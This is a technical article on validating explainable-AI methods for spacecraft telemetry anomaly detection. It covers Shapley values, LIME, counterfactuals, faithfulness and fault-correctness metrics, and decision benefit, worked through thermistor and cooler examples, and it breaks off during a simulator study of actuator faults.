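# Operational validation of explainable AI methods in space systems

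## Spacecraft monitoring and the explanation methods added to it

Uncrewed spacecraft send thousands of measurements of their own condition to the ground by radio, including temperatures, voltages and wheel speeds. A flight control team uses these measurements, called telemetry, to keep the spacecraft healthy and plan what it does next. Operators have started to add artificial intelligence programs to this work. Some learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag departures from it, some diagnose faults, and others draw up schedules. Many of these programs give an answer without a reason that a person could check. An explanation method supplies such a reason, and operational validation assesses whether it is good enough for the people who have to act on it. That depends on who reads the explanation, what they have to decide, and how much time they have left.

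### From a sensor to the control room

Housekeeping telemetry reports the health of a spacecraft. For example, a sensor measures the temperature of a reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel that turns the spacecraft by changing speed, and the onboard computer puts the reading into a packet with many others. *Space segment operability* (2008) sets the European rules for this process. It is a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which space agencies and industry write common engineering requirements.

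The spacecraft can check a reading before anyone on Earth sees it. A limit check compares a reading, such as a temperature, with a lower and an upper bound. An expected-value check compares a status with the value it should have, and a delta check measures how much a reading has changed since an earlier sample. When a reading crosses a limit, the spacecraft reports it to the ground and can also trigger a command. In one flight control procedure at the European Space Agency (ESA), the settings include an out-of-range value, a comparison sign and an event number. If the team has enabled that event, crossing the limit triggers an onboard action.

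Fault protection, also called failure detection, isolation and recovery, sits above these checks. It starts at the lowest level and passes any fault that level cannot solve to the next, with the ground as the last level. For example, an error on a data bus may lead only to a retry, but if retries fail, the spacecraft can switch to a redundant unit. If a hazard threatens the vehicle or its mission, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state. According to ESA's *Safe at last*, this originally meant that the agency's gamma-ray observatory Integral would switch off its instruments and turn to face the Sun for full power.

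ECSS requires any control function that must respond faster than the ground can to run on board. Each mission sets its own ground response time. An explanation written for people therefore cannot affect the fastest decisions, which are made before anyone could read it.

Slower decisions can still have tight deadlines. On 22 September 2021, one of Integral's three active reaction wheels stopped without warning. The satellite began to rotate, data reached the ground only intermittently, and the batteries drained quickly, according to ESA's *Three hours to save Integral* (2021). The old safe mode relied on thrusters that the spacecraft could no longer use, so the team had about three hours to save the mission.

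*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of monitoring spacecraft from the ground. Simple software raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its predefined limits or matches a known fault pattern. Engineers find the subtler anomalies by hand, which is expensive and error-prone.

If the wheel temperature does trip a limit, the spacecraft controller would naturally be the first to read the alarm. Controllers operate the spacecraft using procedures that the engineers have written, and ESA keeps one controller on duty whenever the spacecraft is in use. That controller may be watching several spacecraft. ESA's *Integral operations* mentions a single controller running Integral, the Euclid telescope and one more mission in parallel. The controller has to decide quickly, and the choice is usually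 between applying an approved procedure that fits the alarm and calling an engineer.

A spacecraft operations engineer specialises in how a given part of the spacecraft works. ESA's *Taking control and staying in touch* (2019) lists attitude and orbit control, power, thermal management and onboard computers among the specialities in a flight control team. Engineers diagnose problems, and much of their work is slower-paced. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (housekeeping telemetry), by Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025), describes the routine for the Sentinel-3 ocean and weather satellites at EUMETSAT, Europe's meteorological satellite operator. The on-call engineer gets an automatic report each morning on the previous day, and monthly reports track long-term trends in each subsystem.

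The spacecraft operations manager leads the team and is responsible for all mission operations, including the flight plans and procedures. The manager decides on any response that reduces observing time or departs from the plan. In critical phases, such as launch and the first days in orbit, a flight operations director takes charge of the whole team.

### What detectors and schedulers add

Fixed limits cannot detect an abnormal reading that stays within its permitted range. Trollope and colleagues show a parameter whose average dropped abruptly while its minimum and maximum stayed the same, so it would not have triggered any limit. People could in principle spot such a change on a plot, but Sentinel-3 routinely reports 46,000 parameters, too many to check by eye.

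An anomaly detector takes on part of that watching. Most designs learn from normal data, for want of anything better: mission control teams rarely have complete labelled fault histories, as *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) points out. One common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that engineers train to reproduce its own input. It copies familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the copying error can serve as an alarm score. With *n* input values *x* and their copies *x̂*, the mean absolute error is

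$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\hat{x}_i\right|$$

and the program raises a flag when the score passes a threshold.

The score does not show why a parameter was flagged. On one Sentinel-3 parameter, it exceeded the threshold for two orbits, and the plotted telemetry gave no visible reason. An engineer can then dismiss the flag or spend an afternoon investigating it.

A detector trained on normal data flags behaviour that differs from that data, and much of this behaviour is harmless. The second of the two missions in the ESA benchmark has 31 annotated anomalies and 613 rare nominal events, which are atypical changes that operators expected or planned, such as manoeuvres and calibrations. Kotowski and colleagues note that the same physical event can be of either kind. A reset, for example, is nominal if the ground commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did. None of the algorithms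 in the benchmark could explicitly distinguish the two kinds of event. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), which compares detectors on the same data, describes the data as high-dimensional, noisy, irregular and highly imbalanced.

An automated scheduler takes a list of requested activities, with their durations, priorities and constraints (energy, data storage, temperature, contact with ground stations), and produces a timetable. The team can then load time-tagged commands into an onboard schedule, which releases each command at its set time. The timetable is easy to read, but its contents are hard to explain because it shows only the scheduler's results. For example, an observation may be missing because its instrument needs an hour of heating, the heating would take energy from a more important activity, and that activity cannot move because of a ground-station pass.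 The planners of NASA's Mars 2020 rover deal with such omissions as part of their daily work.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

To explain a system's behaviour, engineers can either choose a model simple enough to read or keep an opaque model and apply a separate procedure to its outputs, which is called post hoc explanation. *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025), a project for ESA, uses "interpretability" for the first approach and "explainability" for the second. It reserves "transparency" for openness about how people build, train and operate a system. Other authors use these terms interchangeably.

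In *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems*, a review of explainable AI (XAI), Cantero, Galafate and colleagues (2024) judge a model's readability by whether a person can work through its calculation by hand or in their head. They also warn that a more readable model may be less accurate. This tendency does not always hold. On the second mission of the ESA benchmark, some simple statistical detectors outscored the neural networks, though every score was low on the full set of channels.

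The methods below differ in what they take in and in what they can answer.

| Method | Input | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | New readings and a store of normal ones | A distance, with the closest stored cases | How far is this from anything in the normal record? |
| Decision tree | Readings | A label and the tests that led to it | Which rules produced this label? |
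| LIME | One case, the model, altered copies of the case | A weight for each input | Which inputs sway the output around this case? |
| Shapley values | One case, the model, a stand-in for missing inputs | A share of the output for each input | How much did each input add? |
| Counterfactual | One case, the model, a wanted output | An altered case that yields that output | What would have had to differ for there to be no alarm? |
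| Causal graph | Symptoms and a map of what affects what | Candidate causes and the paths from them | What could have produced these readings? |
| Written reasons from a language model | Alarm data, often with logs or manuals | A passage of text | How would one put the reason in words? |

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is both a detector and its own explanation. The program describes each orbit by a few statistics, finds the *k* most similar orbits in the training data, and scores the new orbit by its distance from them, for instance by the average

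$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert x-x_{(j)}\rVert$$

where $x_{(j)}$ is the *j*-th nearest stored orbit. The version at EUMETSAT uses the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, all scaled to comparable units. Suppose that a new orbit has the same minimum and maximum as its closest neighbour, a mean lower by 0.15 and a standard deviation lower by 0.01 (invented values). The squared distance is 0.0225 + 0.0001, so the mean accounts for over 99 per cent of it. An engineer with no training in data science can follow that sum, and can plot the point to see it.

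A **decision tree** is a branching series of tests. A small one might check whether the wheel's motor current is above a set value, then whether the wheel's speed is below another, and end at the label "high friction". The tests along that path explain the label. Larger trees are harder to read, and nobody can keep track of several hundred branches at once.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It treats the model *f* as a sealed box. The program makes many altered copies *z* of the case *x*, for example by blanking out stretches of a signal, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of inputs, to those outputs:

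$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more importance to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The weights in *g* are an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed. They describe the simple stand-in, which may fit the real model badly. The altered copies can also be physically impossible, such as a motor that draws no current at full speed, and the real model's response to them may be arbitrary.

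**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who worked together. Here the players are inputs and the payout is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) is the best-known adaptation. For a set *N* of *n* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the output when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

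The bracket is what *i* adds when it joins the group *S*, and the fraction weights these additions so that their sum is the average over every order of adding the inputs. For example, an alarm score that depends on wheel current and wheel temperature might be 0.1 with neither input, 0.5 with current alone, 0.2 with temperature alone and 0.9 with both. Current adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. Temperature adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The shares sum to 0.8, which is the rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

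A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to choose a replacement, such as an average value or a sample of past data, and the choice affects the shares. The number of groups also doubles with every added input. The 58 monitored channels of the benchmark's first mission form about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ groups, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of groups. For telemetry forecasts, Kotowski and colleagues reduce the number of inputs by cutting the series into time windows and treating each window as one input, which shows when the influential data occurred.

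A **counterfactual explanation** is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. The ESA project uses CoMTE, which replaces whole channels of a flagged signal with channels from a normal example until the alarm clears, and tries to replace as few as possible. Engineers then see the anomalous signal beside a nominal one, much as they already do when comparing plots. However, several different swaps may clear the same alarm, and a successful swap only shows how the detector responds. If replacing the temperature channel clears the alarm, it does not follow that heat caused the fault.

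**Causal graphs** address that last gap, using arrows that run from each component or quantity to those it affects. When the cooling of one of Sentinel-3's infrared instruments stops, sensitive detectors pick up odd temperatures across the spacecraft, heaters respond, and gas escaping from the warming instrument pushes on the satellite enough to change the reaction wheel speeds. An attribution could correctly rank a wheel speed first, but a causal graph lets the engineer follow the arrows back to the cooler. EUMETSAT's tools use a related, simpler idea, suppressing flags on "follower" parameters when an "influencer" is already an outlier. If engineers draw the graph, it covers only the faults they thought of, and if a program infers it from telemetry, it can mistake correlation for causation.

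Language models can turn an alarm and its context into a paragraph that a controller can read in seconds. But these models are also opaque, and a plausible account of a wheel fault may not match anything the detector computed, so the text needs its own supporting evidence. Kotowski and colleagues built a tool for summarising mission reports that attaches to each point the source passages that most influenced it, three by default, with scores from 0 to 1. They caution that language models invent things and that users rely on them too much.

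The same project tailors its explanations to different staff. Managers get a short account of the anomaly and its root cause, operations engineers get a ranked list of affected parameters and a comparison with nominal signals, and AI engineers use the output to investigate false alarms. The promise of a root cause is the most ambitious, because the service uses LIME and CoMTE, which probe the model and contain no knowledge of the hardware.

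### Verification and validation

Engineers separate two questions about any system. Verification establishes that they built it as specified, and validation establishes that it is fit for its intended use. (Spacecraft documents also speak of "telecommand verification", which only means confirming that a command arrived and ran.)

Verifying an explanation method mostly means checking its software and arithmetic. If exact Shapley values do not sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, there is a bug. The tool also fails verification if it takes ten minutes to produce a report that the specification requires within one. A team can make these checks without an operator.

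Validating an explanation method requires specifying who will use it and for what decision. A ranking of channels that helps an AI engineer remove false alarms may not help a controller at night decide whether to run a procedure or wake a colleague. Validation also requires a stated claim about the explanation. The claim may be that it accurately reflects the model's calculation (faithfulness), identifies the real fault (fault correctness) or improves people's decisions (decision benefit), and each of these needs a different test. Meeting every item of the specification does not guarantee that a program will direct engineers to the faulty component.

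## The three claims an explanation can make, and how each is tested

An explanation can describe a program accurately and still lead an engineer to the wrong component. Suppose a cooled instrument has two thermistors, which are resistors that measure temperature. A detector computes an alarm score from thermistor 1 only, but thermistor 2 sits next to it and always gives the same reading. The cooler stops, both readings climb, and the alarm score rises 4 points above its normal average. An attribution method then divides those 4 points between the thermistors.

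Faithfulness is the claim that the shares reflect what the detector computed, and fault correctness is the claim that they point to the part of the spacecraft that failed. Both are claims about a mechanism. Decision benefit is the claim that the team makes better decisions with the explanation than with the same alarm alone.

### One formula, two answers

To apply the Shapley formula, a program needs a score *v* for each group of inputs. Measured from the normal average, *v* is 0 with neither thermistor and 4 with both. For one thermistor alone, the program has to fill in the other reading, and there are two common ways to do that:

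$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the readings in the group and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones.

The interventional version, on the left, draws the missing reading from its normal range, whatever the other thermistor shows. A hot thermistor 1 with a normal thermistor 2 gives a score of 4. A hot thermistor 2 with a normal thermistor 1 gives 0, because the detector ignores thermistor 2. Averaging over the two possible orders,

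$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(4-0)=4\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(4-4)=0$$

The conditional version fills the gap with whatever normally accompanies the known reading. Since the thermistors always agree, a hot thermistor 2 implies a hot thermistor 1, so either one alone gives 4:

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(4-4)=2\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(4-4)=2$$

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same construction to argue for the interventional version. Their function takes two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and returns the first. When both are 1, the conditional method credits the unused second input with half of the difference between the output and its average. An opposing view, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces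 to Adler and colleagues, is that the information an input carries is what matters, so an unused input may deserve a share of the credit.

The choice between (4, 0) and (2, 2) depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer who wants to know what happens to the alarms if thermistor 1 breaks needs (4, 0), because the detector would then miss a real rise in temperature. An engineer who wants to know which readings carried evidence of warming could reasonably prefer (2, 2). The faithful answer is (4, 0), because faithfulness concerns the detector's computation.

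Each version also has a practical drawback. The conditional version needs a model of how the inputs vary together, which is easy to build for two identical thermistors but hard for thousands of channels. The interventional version feeds the detector combinations that were absent from its training data, such as one hot and one cold thermistor side by side. That does no harm in this example, but a detector that reads both thermistors might treat the mismatch as an anomaly. The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore treats a "Shapley value" as underdetermined until its author says which version it is.

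Neither answer identifies the cooler, because the formula divides the score among the inputs and the cooler is not an input. Suppose the team adds the cooler's motor current as a third channel, and this current always drops when the thermistors warm up. The new channel's interventional share is 0 because the detector does not use it. The conditional share of each of the three channels becomes 4/3, so the cooler ties with both thermistors. A heater that always switches off in response to the warmth would get the same share as the cooler, although its switching off is a consequence of the fault.

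*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that uses a map of causes among the inputs. If the map has arrows from the cooler to both thermistors, the cooler adds 4 when it joins before thermistor 1 and nothing when it joins after. The shares are then 2 for the cooler, 2 for thermistor 1 and 0 for thermistor 2. The cooler gets a share because someone put those arrows in the map. Janzing and colleagues similarly note that their own causal language describes how inputs cause outputs inside the algorithm, but not what causes what in the world.

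### Testing faithfulness

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their claimed importance and watches the model's output. *RISE* (2018) introduced it for images, blanking out the most important pixels step by step and measuring the area under the curve of outputs. With telemetry, a tester can replace a channel by its normal value. If $x^{(j)}$ is the input after *j* of *n* replacements, the area is

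$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[f(x^{(j-1)})+f(x^{(j)})\right]$$

A low value is good because the output should drop sharply once the important inputs are removed. The insertion test starts from all-normal values and restores the channels in the same order. It uses the same formula, but a high value is good.

The ranking from (4, 0) removes thermistor 1 first, which gives scores of 4, 0, 0 and an area of 1. The opposite ranking gives scores of 4, 4, 0 and an area of 3. The shares (2, 2) are tied, so their result depends on which thermistor the software happens to remove first.

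Deletion tests only the order of the inputs. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe, also tests the sizes of the shares:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi-\left[f(x)-f(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

*I* is a change to the input. The first term is the drop in output that the attribution predicts for that change, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A normal thermistor is coded as 0 and a hot one as 1. If a tester cools one thermistor at a time, the attribution (4, 0) predicts both drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The shares (2, 2) predict a drop of 2 each time, but the actual drops are 4 and 0, so the infidelity is 4.

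If the tester always cools both together, each attribution predicts a drop of 4 and has an infidelity of 0. Only this paired change is physically realistic, and it cannot tell a faithful attribution from an unfaithful one. The change that can tell them apart gives the detector data that the spacecraft would never send.

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid unrealistic inputs with ROAR (remove and retrain), which removes the top-ranked inputs, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls by more than it does after random removals. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, though it requires a lot of computation. However, it would mislead a tester in the thermistor case. Without thermistor 1, the retrained detector would learn to use thermistor 2 and work just as well, so the faithful ranking would look wrong. This is a realistic problem because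 spacecraft carry redundant sensors on purpose.

Parameter randomisation tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. They compared the attributions before and after, partly by Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

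$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in rank of input *i*. A correlation near 1 means failure, because the same explanation came out of a model that no longer knew anything.

The widely used methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same picture however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The pictures from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been scrambled, although the signed rank correlation had already dropped to about zero. Engineers who judge attributions on a telemetry plot by eye could easily miss a similar change.

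A simpler version of this check uses the thermistors. Replacing the detector with one that reads only thermistor 2 changes the interventional shares from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The conditional shares remain (2, 2), so they do not reveal that the program has changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes this test depends on the task and the data. On purpose-built images with several objects, guided backpropagation also passed. A mission would therefore have to run the check on its own detector and telemetry. Adebayo and colleagues also retrained models on shuffled labels, but that test does not directly apply to a detector that learns from unlabelled normal data.

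*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines stability as the similarity of explanations when the input, the training data or the model's settings change. For changes to the input, Yeh and colleagues measure the largest shift in the attribution within a distance *r*:

$$\text{max-sensitivity}=\sup_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

A large value is a warning that two nearly identical alarms may come with different rankings. But a small value is little evidence that an explanation is good, because a program that printed "thermistor 1" beside every alarm would get a perfect score of 0. If the detector itself reacts abruptly to a small change, a faithful explanation also has to change abruptly.

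These measures can also contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, reports that few have a threshold for a good score. A single faithfulness score in a supplier's document is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier also gives the replacement values, the kinds of change and the scores of competing methods.

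### Testing fault correctness

A test of fault correctness needs a confirmed cause that does not come from the explanation. Engineers may have established it in an investigation, or they may have caused the fault themselves in a simulator. The usual measure is top-*k* accuracy, the proportion of faults for which the confirmed cause is among the first *k* candidates. *MetaRCA* (2026), which diagnoses failures in cloud software, writes it as

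$$\text{AC@}k=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{rank}(g_a)\le k\right]$$

where *A* is the set of faults and $g_a$ is the confirmed cause of fault *a*. If a method puts the right component in its first three for 12 out of 20 faults, AC@3 is 0.6. For the stopped cooler, a list that contains only thermistors scores 0 at any *k*.

How good an AC@*k* score is also depends on the number of candidates. A random ordering of *m* candidates has the cause in its first *k* with probability *k*/*m*. With three guesses, this probability is about 5 per cent for the 58 monitored channels of the ESA benchmark's first mission and 50 per cent for six channels of one subsystem. An AC@3 of 0.6 would therefore be impressive for the 58 channels but poor for the six.

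If a fault has several causes, authors count in different ways. *Efficient Fault Localization in a Cloud Stack Using End-to-End Application Service Topology* (2025) keeps the name AC@*k* but gives partial credit:

$$\text{AC@}k=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\left[R_a[i]\in V_a\right]}{\min(k,|V_a|)}$$

$V_a$ is the set of true causes and $R_a[i]$ is the *i*-th candidate. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) instead proposes RC-top-*k*, which gives full credit if at least one true cause is among the first *k* candidates. It also reports HitRate@150, the fraction of the *c* true causes that appear among the first 1.5*c* candidates. Suppose a stuck valve and a failed heater together caused a fault, and only the valve is among the first three candidates. RC-top-3 is then 1, while AC@3 and HitRate@150 are both 0.5, so a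 supplier could honestly report either value as top-three accuracy.

Authors also disagree on what a cause is. *NetCause* (2026), on faults in large computer networks, accepts only exact matches and gives no credit for correlated signals downstream of the fault. Its own system ranked a correct cause first in 35.5 per cent of incidents under that rule. Work on sensor data often uses a looser definition. *Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, equates the true causes of an anomaly with its "relevant dimensions", meaning the affected channels. *TeVAE* (2024), on a detector for multichannel data, assumes that the channel with the highest individual score is the root cause. In the example of the stopped cooler, that assumption would send the engineer to a thermistor.

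The ESA benchmark scores the list of affected subsystems and channels. From true positives *TP*, false positives *FP* and false negatives *FN*, it computes a precision *P*, a recall *R* and an F-score, which in its general form is

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

where β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Kotowski and colleagues count a subsystem as found if it has at least one annotated channel and at least one detected channel during the anomaly, even if these are different channels. The score shows whether a tool narrows the engineers' search. A tool that flagged both thermistors could still score perfectly without any mention of the cooler.

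An explanation can also identify the right fault but be unfaithful to the detector. A program that printed "check the cooler" beside every hot-instrument alarm would have a top-1 accuracy of 1 on this event, even though its text does not depend on the detector's score. It would print the same advice if direct sunlight had warmed the instrument. A useful test set therefore includes events with similar symptoms but different causes.

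### Testing decision benefit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of giving it to the people who decide. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking action *a* when the true state is *s*, the benefit is

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid\text{tool with explanation}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid\text{same tool without it}\right]$$

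The comparison group must have the same alarms. If it has no tool at all, the difference includes the benefit of the detector.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output gives no new information to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Any benefit comes from helping real people use data they could not fully work through themselves. This makes it possible to estimate the potential benefit before any trial.

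Suppose a controller sees a hot-instrument alarm at night and must decide whether to call an engineer. One alarm in five means a stopped cooler, and the rest are harmless effects of sunlight. The losses, which are invented, are 1 for calling an engineer, 10 for ignoring a stopped cooler and 0 for ignoring a harmless alarm. The average loss per alarm is 1 if the controller always calls, 2 if the controller never calls, and 0.2 if the controller calls only when the cooler has stopped. A team that already calls every time can therefore gain at most 0.8 per alarm from any explanation, and nothing if the available telemetry cannot distinguish a stopped cooler from sunlight.

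Explanations often fail to improve decisions even where there is room for improvement. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found adding explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Explanations brought no observable overall improvement, as people decided better with them when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. This is troubling for flight controllers, whose detectors often flag harmless behaviour.

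Faithfulness scores are much easier to obtain than decision data, but in image tasks they have mostly not predicted decision benefit. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared deletion scores with practical usefulness to people in three scenarios and found a weak, possibly negative, relationship. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) extends the comparison to insertion and another fidelity measure, neither of which predicted usefulness better. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, showing people attribution maps made the human-AI team perform worse than the AI alone.

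Two newer papers compare automated measures of explanations with people's ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated measures of counterfactual explanations matched human ratings only weakly, and that combining several measures did not reliably improve the match. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods with professional analysts, found no positive association between standard measures and how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. Shorter explanations were associated with lower confidence. Ratings of clarity and confidence do not measure decision quality, since a person can be confident and wrong. None of this work used spacecraft telemetry, so the results may not hold for engineers who know their subsystem well. Still, a supplier cannot assume that a good deletion score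 will lead to good decisions.

Fault correctness does not guarantee decision benefit either. If the approved procedure is to call the thermal engineer about any hot instrument, naming the cooler does not change what the controller does that night. The shares (4, 0) could still improve a decision without identifying any fault. They show the engineer that the alarm depends on a single sensor, which is a good reason to check thermistor 2. If thermistor 2 were cold, the engineer would suspect a broken sensor and leave the cooler alone.

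### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The spacecraft examples below are illustrative.

| Level | People and task | Spacecraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a computed stand-in for quality | Deletion scores on stored telemetry |
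| Human-grounded | People, who need not be experts, on a simplified task | Volunteers see readings and an explanation, then predict whether the detector will raise an alarm |
| Application-grounded | Experts on the real task or part of it | Operations engineers diagnose alarms with and without the explanation |

Functionally grounded tests are quick and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate after tests with people have validated that kind of model or measure, or while a method is too immature for such tests. In practice, though, researchers usually compute a score first and may test with people later.

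Human-grounded tests suit general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter that output. A volunteer who predicts the detector's output well understands the detector, but this is not evidence that an engineer would trace the fault to the cooler.

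For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person helps someone else do the same task. In a control room, the natural equivalent would be a short note from the thermal engineer.

The levels do not correspond one-to-one with the three claims. A computer can check fault correctness against a file of confirmed causes, without human participants. A session with real flight controllers and real alarms does not test decision benefit if the organisers only collect opinions afterwards.

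### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that many of these tests would be unnecessary if engineers chose a readable model. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. A separate explanation of an opaque model, she argues, must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the original would not be needed. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are.

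A copy can also match every output while relying on different inputs from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that relied on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, the simple model would not show how COMPAS works. Likewise, a copy of the thermistor detector that read only thermistor 2 would match every alarm.

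Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. Some simple detectors led on the ESA benchmark's second mission, which is consistent with her argument.

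One reply is that Rudin's argument against explanations applies mainly to copies of a model. The shares (4, 0) do not reproduce the detector, but they show exactly how its score splits between its inputs. Rudin objects that such narrow explanations leave out too much. A map of which parts of an image a classifier uses does not show how it uses them, and the maps for the labels "husky" and "flute" can be nearly identical.

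Another objection is that readable models take more computation and expert time to build, and that many organisations lack people with the training. Rudin concedes this, but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. For telemetry, much of the work is reducing raw signals to features that an engineer recognises, as EUMETSAT did with its four statistics per orbit.

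Readability also needs testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim question whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, and how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that stores few examples. Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field. A flight control team would have to test whether its own engineers can follow the model in the time they have.

Most importantly for fault diagnosis, a readable model establishes only faithfulness. The rule "Raise an alarm if thermistor 1 exceeds its limit" is easy to read, but it does not mention the cooler. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this field means how a model works rather than how the world works.

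She proposes two policies. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. A mission could follow the milder policy with little extra work by running a nearest-neighbour detector on the same telemetry and publishing both sets of results.

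## Computer tests on benchmark and simulated telemetry

A computer can check whether an explanation names the right fault only if someone has recorded what went wrong, and labelled fault histories are rare. Researchers therefore create faults themselves, either by weakening a thruster in a simulator or by corrupting stored telemetry, so they know exactly which channels they disturbed. These tests are easy to repeat, and most of them address fault correctness.

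### Weakened actuators in a simulator

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin of the University of Maryland compared LIME and SHAP on thruster and reaction wheel faults, using the spacecraft simulation software Basilisk. In the simpler scenario, the spacecraft turns to a set orientation and holds it against a small constant torque. In the harder one, it starts 100 metres from an inactive target and closes to within a metre. The starting position and orientation are either the same on every flight or different each time.

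To create a fault, Narayan and Martin put a software module between the controller and the actuator. For a limited time, it passes on only a fraction δ of each command on one axis:

$$u_{\text{applied}}=\delta\,u_{\text{commanded}},\qquad 0\le\delta<1$$

If δ is 0.25 and the controller commands a torque of 1 newton-metre from a wheel, the wheel delivers 0.25. Either value could be normal by itself, so the evidence of a fault is the difference between them. The main test therefore accepts both the commanded and the applied torque on that axis as correct answers.

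In each run, Narayan and Martin trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on 15 simulated flights and tested it on another. They then used LIME and SHAP to score the input channels at every moment the forest had correctly flagged as faulty, and averaged those scores over the flight. Most of their results come from 1,000 faulty test flights per scenario.

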